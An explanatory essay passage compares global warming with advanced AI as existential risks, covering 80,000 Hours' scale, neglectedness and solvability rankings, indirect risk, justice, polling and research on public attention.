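The effects of warming on societies are much less certain than the physics. Katherine Richardson, a scientist in Copenhagen, pointed out to Harlan that nearly all human progress since the Stone Age took place within a narrow range of temperatures. She does not know whether people could thrive in a world 2 or 3 °C warmer, and she warned that humanity might lose control of the process. This uncertainty is a reason to cut emissions, but it does not move warming above AI in the ranking, because people know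 even less about what advanced AI would do.

### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

80,000 Hours combines several of these considerations into one method. It asks how much good an additional person or dollar would do, and divides the answer into three factors:

- Scale is the good done by solving a given share of the problem.
- Solvability is the share of the problem that would be solved by increasing the resources for it by a given percentage.
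- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person or dollar would increase those resources.

Multiplying these three factors gives the good done by one extra person or dollar. Neglectedness matters because people usually take the best opportunities first, so the 100,000th person to join a field will probably achieve less than the hundredth.

In its profile of climate change, 80,000 Hours judges the scale of the problem as large but well below that of other existential risks. It rates climate change as unusually solvable, because emissions are a clear measure of success and governments have seen which policies work. German subsidies, for example, helped cut the cost of solar panels by 92% between 2000 and 2020. But climate change is much less neglected than the other dangers. World spending on it rose from about $640 billion a year in 2019 and 2020 to $1,265 billion in the latest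 estimate available to 80,000 Hours in 2024.

In October 2024, 80,000 Hours moved climate change out of its top category to sit alongside global health. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems* puts risks from advanced AI first and estimates that only about 1,000 people work on keeping AI systems under control and aligned with human aims.

The ranking depends heavily on neglectedness, as a rough calculation shows. If each of those 1,000 people costs $300,000 a year, the field spends $300 million. One more dollar would then raise AI spending by about 4,200 times the percentage by which it would raise climate spending. Suppose that the scale is 30 million expected deaths from AI and 83 million from warming, which favors climate, and that climate is also ten times as solvable. The extra dollar would still do about 150 times as much good if it went to AI.

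However, the $1,265 billion includes investments that companies make for profit, such as solar farms. A donor who funds climate policy research adds to a much smaller pool of charitable climate spending, which 80,000 Hours estimates at $5 billion to $10 billion a year. At $10 billion, AI's advantage falls from 150 times to about 1.2 times, and at $5 billion, climate comes out ahead. Counting future generations would restore AI's lead, but someone who counts only present people could reasonably rank either problem first.

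Estimates of spending on pathogen risks vary just as widely. In the climate profile, 80,000 Hours puts biosecurity spending at about $3 billion a year, including $1 billion to prevent catastrophic pandemics. Its 2024 update implies more than $100 billion, perhaps because that estimate includes much more ordinary disease control.

Some members of the effective altruism movement have objected to the method. *Updated climate change problem profile* (2019) proposed raising climate's score for neglectedness from 2 to 6, but settled on 4 after criticism. In the scoring system 80,000 Hours then used, every two points stood for a factor of ten, so the first proposal would have made climate work look a hundred times as valuable without any change in the climate itself.

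A crowded field can also contain neglected areas. For example, 80,000 Hours thinks few researchers study how climate change interacts with other catastrophic risks. But an area may be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress in it. If a thousand people worked on controlling AI and achieved nothing, joining them would be a poor use of a career.

The method compares ways to spend a small additional amount, such as another million dollars, so its ranking would be a bad guide to dividing a trillion. 80,000 Hours thinks the world should spend more on climate change than it does now, and it is not recommending that governments move their climate budgets to AI.

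### How large is climate's indirect risk?

Global warming would rank higher if it made other existential risks much worse. An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile put the direct risk of extinction from warming at about 1 in 10,000. Its guess for warming's contribution to other existential risks was at most ten times as large, or about 1 in 1,000. The current version puts the direct risk below 1 in 1,000,000 and the indirect risk at about 1 in 10,000.

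Critics objected to the earlier version because indirect risk need not be a particular multiple of direct risk. The revision illustrates their point. Better evidence that temperatures will not rise by 10 °C is a good reason to lower the direct risk, but a much weaker reason to lower the indirect risk tenfold, because a war over water might begin at 2.5 °C. The profile contains no separate calculation of how likely warming is to cause such a war.

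Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the profile, defended an estimate of 1 in 10,000 when replying to a critic. He argued that the proposed disasters required many unlikely events to coincide, and that a large catastrophe would still fall far short of an existential one. He put the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 10,000 directly and 1 in 1,000 indirectly. On those figures, warming would have to cause about a tenth of the nuclear risk to add 1 in 10,000. That share is within the 3% to 20% of conflict risk that experts in the study by Mach and colleagues attributed to climate, but their estimate covered wars within countries.

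80,000 Hours also argues that people should usually work on the more direct danger. Someone who fears that warming could lead to a pandemic can improve vaccines instead of cutting emissions. Critics replied that direct work may fail, for example if the safety of AI depends entirely on relations between governments in 2035, whatever safety researchers do. That possibility is a good reason to consider diplomacy, but it supports climate work only if emissions strongly affect those relations.

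In 2019, *Does climate change deserve more attention within EA* suggested treating climate change as a multiplier of existential risk, even if it is probably not an existential risk itself. Other dangers can also be multipliers, including the race to build AI and an engineered pandemic that makes governments suspicious of one another. Warming would move above AI for this reason only if it increased other risks by much more than AI does.

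In *Climate change*, a forum discussion of the profile, one reader criticised the profile's claim that nothing in the IPCC's report suggests the end of civilisation, even allowing for "unknown unknowns". The IPCC had said that its estimate of climate sensitivity was robust to unknown errors, but had not said the same about how societies would cope. The profile's author replied that physics and past climates limit how hot an unknown feedback could make the Earth. His reply is convincing about temperature but does not address how societies would cope. Another reader added that scientists may avoid studying collapse for fear of seeming alarmist, so the IPCC has little research on it to summarise.

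### Who bears the damage?

Warming does the most harm to poor people in hot countries, who have emitted the least. 80,000 Hours leaves this out of its rankings, which count only total welfare, though it accepts that justice may motivate many people. Someone might think that harming others for one's own benefit is worse than failing to protect them from a danger one did not create. On that view, cutting emissions is a duty as well as a good cause for a person who flies often and heats a large house.

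Giving extra weight to deaths among the poorest can also change the ranking. If those deaths count double and nearly all the victims of warming are very poor, the 26 million deaths at 2.8 °C count as up to 52 million. Warming then ranks above a 0.38% risk from AI but still far below a 10% risk.

The risk of extinction can be unjust even though extinction would kill rich and poor alike. A few companies in rich countries are building advanced AI, and a farmer in Malawi who has no say in their decisions would die with everyone else if they failed to control it. An engineered pandemic would probably hit poor countries hardest, because they would wait longest for vaccines. Justice is therefore a reason to rank warming higher mainly because the injustice is already happening and the victims contributed so little to the warming.

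### Two worried groups

In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schliesser describes two almost separate groups of scientifically educated people, one expecting disaster from warming and the other from AI. He does not try to explain their separation, but he suspects it has allowed people in many societies to associate fear of warming with the centre-left and fear of AI with the libertarian right.

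Schliesser thinks people worried about AI should study why the climate movement has failed. Governments have known the cause of warming for decades, but they disagree about who should pay, how much risk to accept and what kind of society they want. Researchers who hope to align AI with human aims face a similar problem because people have different aims. Schliesser admits that his comparison relies partly on a pun on "alignment". It is still useful because a technical method for making AI safe would not help if rival companies and governments refused to use it.

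American voters do not fit the political pattern he suspects. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports an online poll of 2,064 adults that Public First conducted for Politico on 13–15 September. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. Harris voters were also more likely to support a pause in AI development (58% compared with 44%).

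Overall, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought this almost certain. More people wanted to pause AI development (48%) than to continue it (31%). About half believed that AI leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The poll took place within days of Coxon's widely reported resignation from Anthropic, which may have raised the numbers.

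Many people also think warming could be fatal. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, which 80,000 Hours cites, 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed" because of climate change. These polls show that people fear both dangers, but they aren't evidence of how large either risk is, and they don't show which danger people fear more, since different people answered different questions.

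If Hammitt is right that people fear new risks more than familiar ones, they may worry too much about AI and too little about warming. He told Broad and Metz that AI alarms people because they don't understand it or feel in control of it. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, similarly told Harlan that people get used to things that happen gradually.

This explains some of the fear but does not prove it excessive. Hammitt can say that people are too afraid of flying because deaths from flying and driving have been counted. Nobody has comparable figures for advanced AI. A new and poorly understood danger deserves some extra caution, because humanity might not survive the first serious accident.

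### Does attention to one danger take it from another?

Climate campaigners fear that concern about AI draws attention away from climate change. Harlan reported that AI safety was expected to be on the agenda when Trump met the Chinese president Xi Jinping that week, but climate change was not, although the two countries emit the most greenhouse gas. AI may not have displaced it, because Trump calls climate change a hoax and would have had little wish to discuss it anyway.

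The best experiments on the question compare different worries about AI. SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) describes three online experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines describing AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits.

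The warnings of catastrophe made people more afraid of it but did not reduce their concern about present harms such as discrimination, false information and lost jobs. People remained more worried about those harms than about extinction. This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction makes the public forget the harms AI already causes.

Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether warnings about AI reduce concern about warming. They also measured stated worry, which may be easier to divide between risks than money or time. A voter can fear both disasters at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space and an engineer can take only one job.

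Companies face the same choice. In 2020 Google planned to run entirely on carbon-free energy by 2030, and Microsoft promised to remove more carbon than it emitted by the same year. According to Harlan, both companies' emissions are still rising as they compete to build AI. The money and electricity they spend on AI are a more obvious problem for the climate than the attention people give to AI's dangers.
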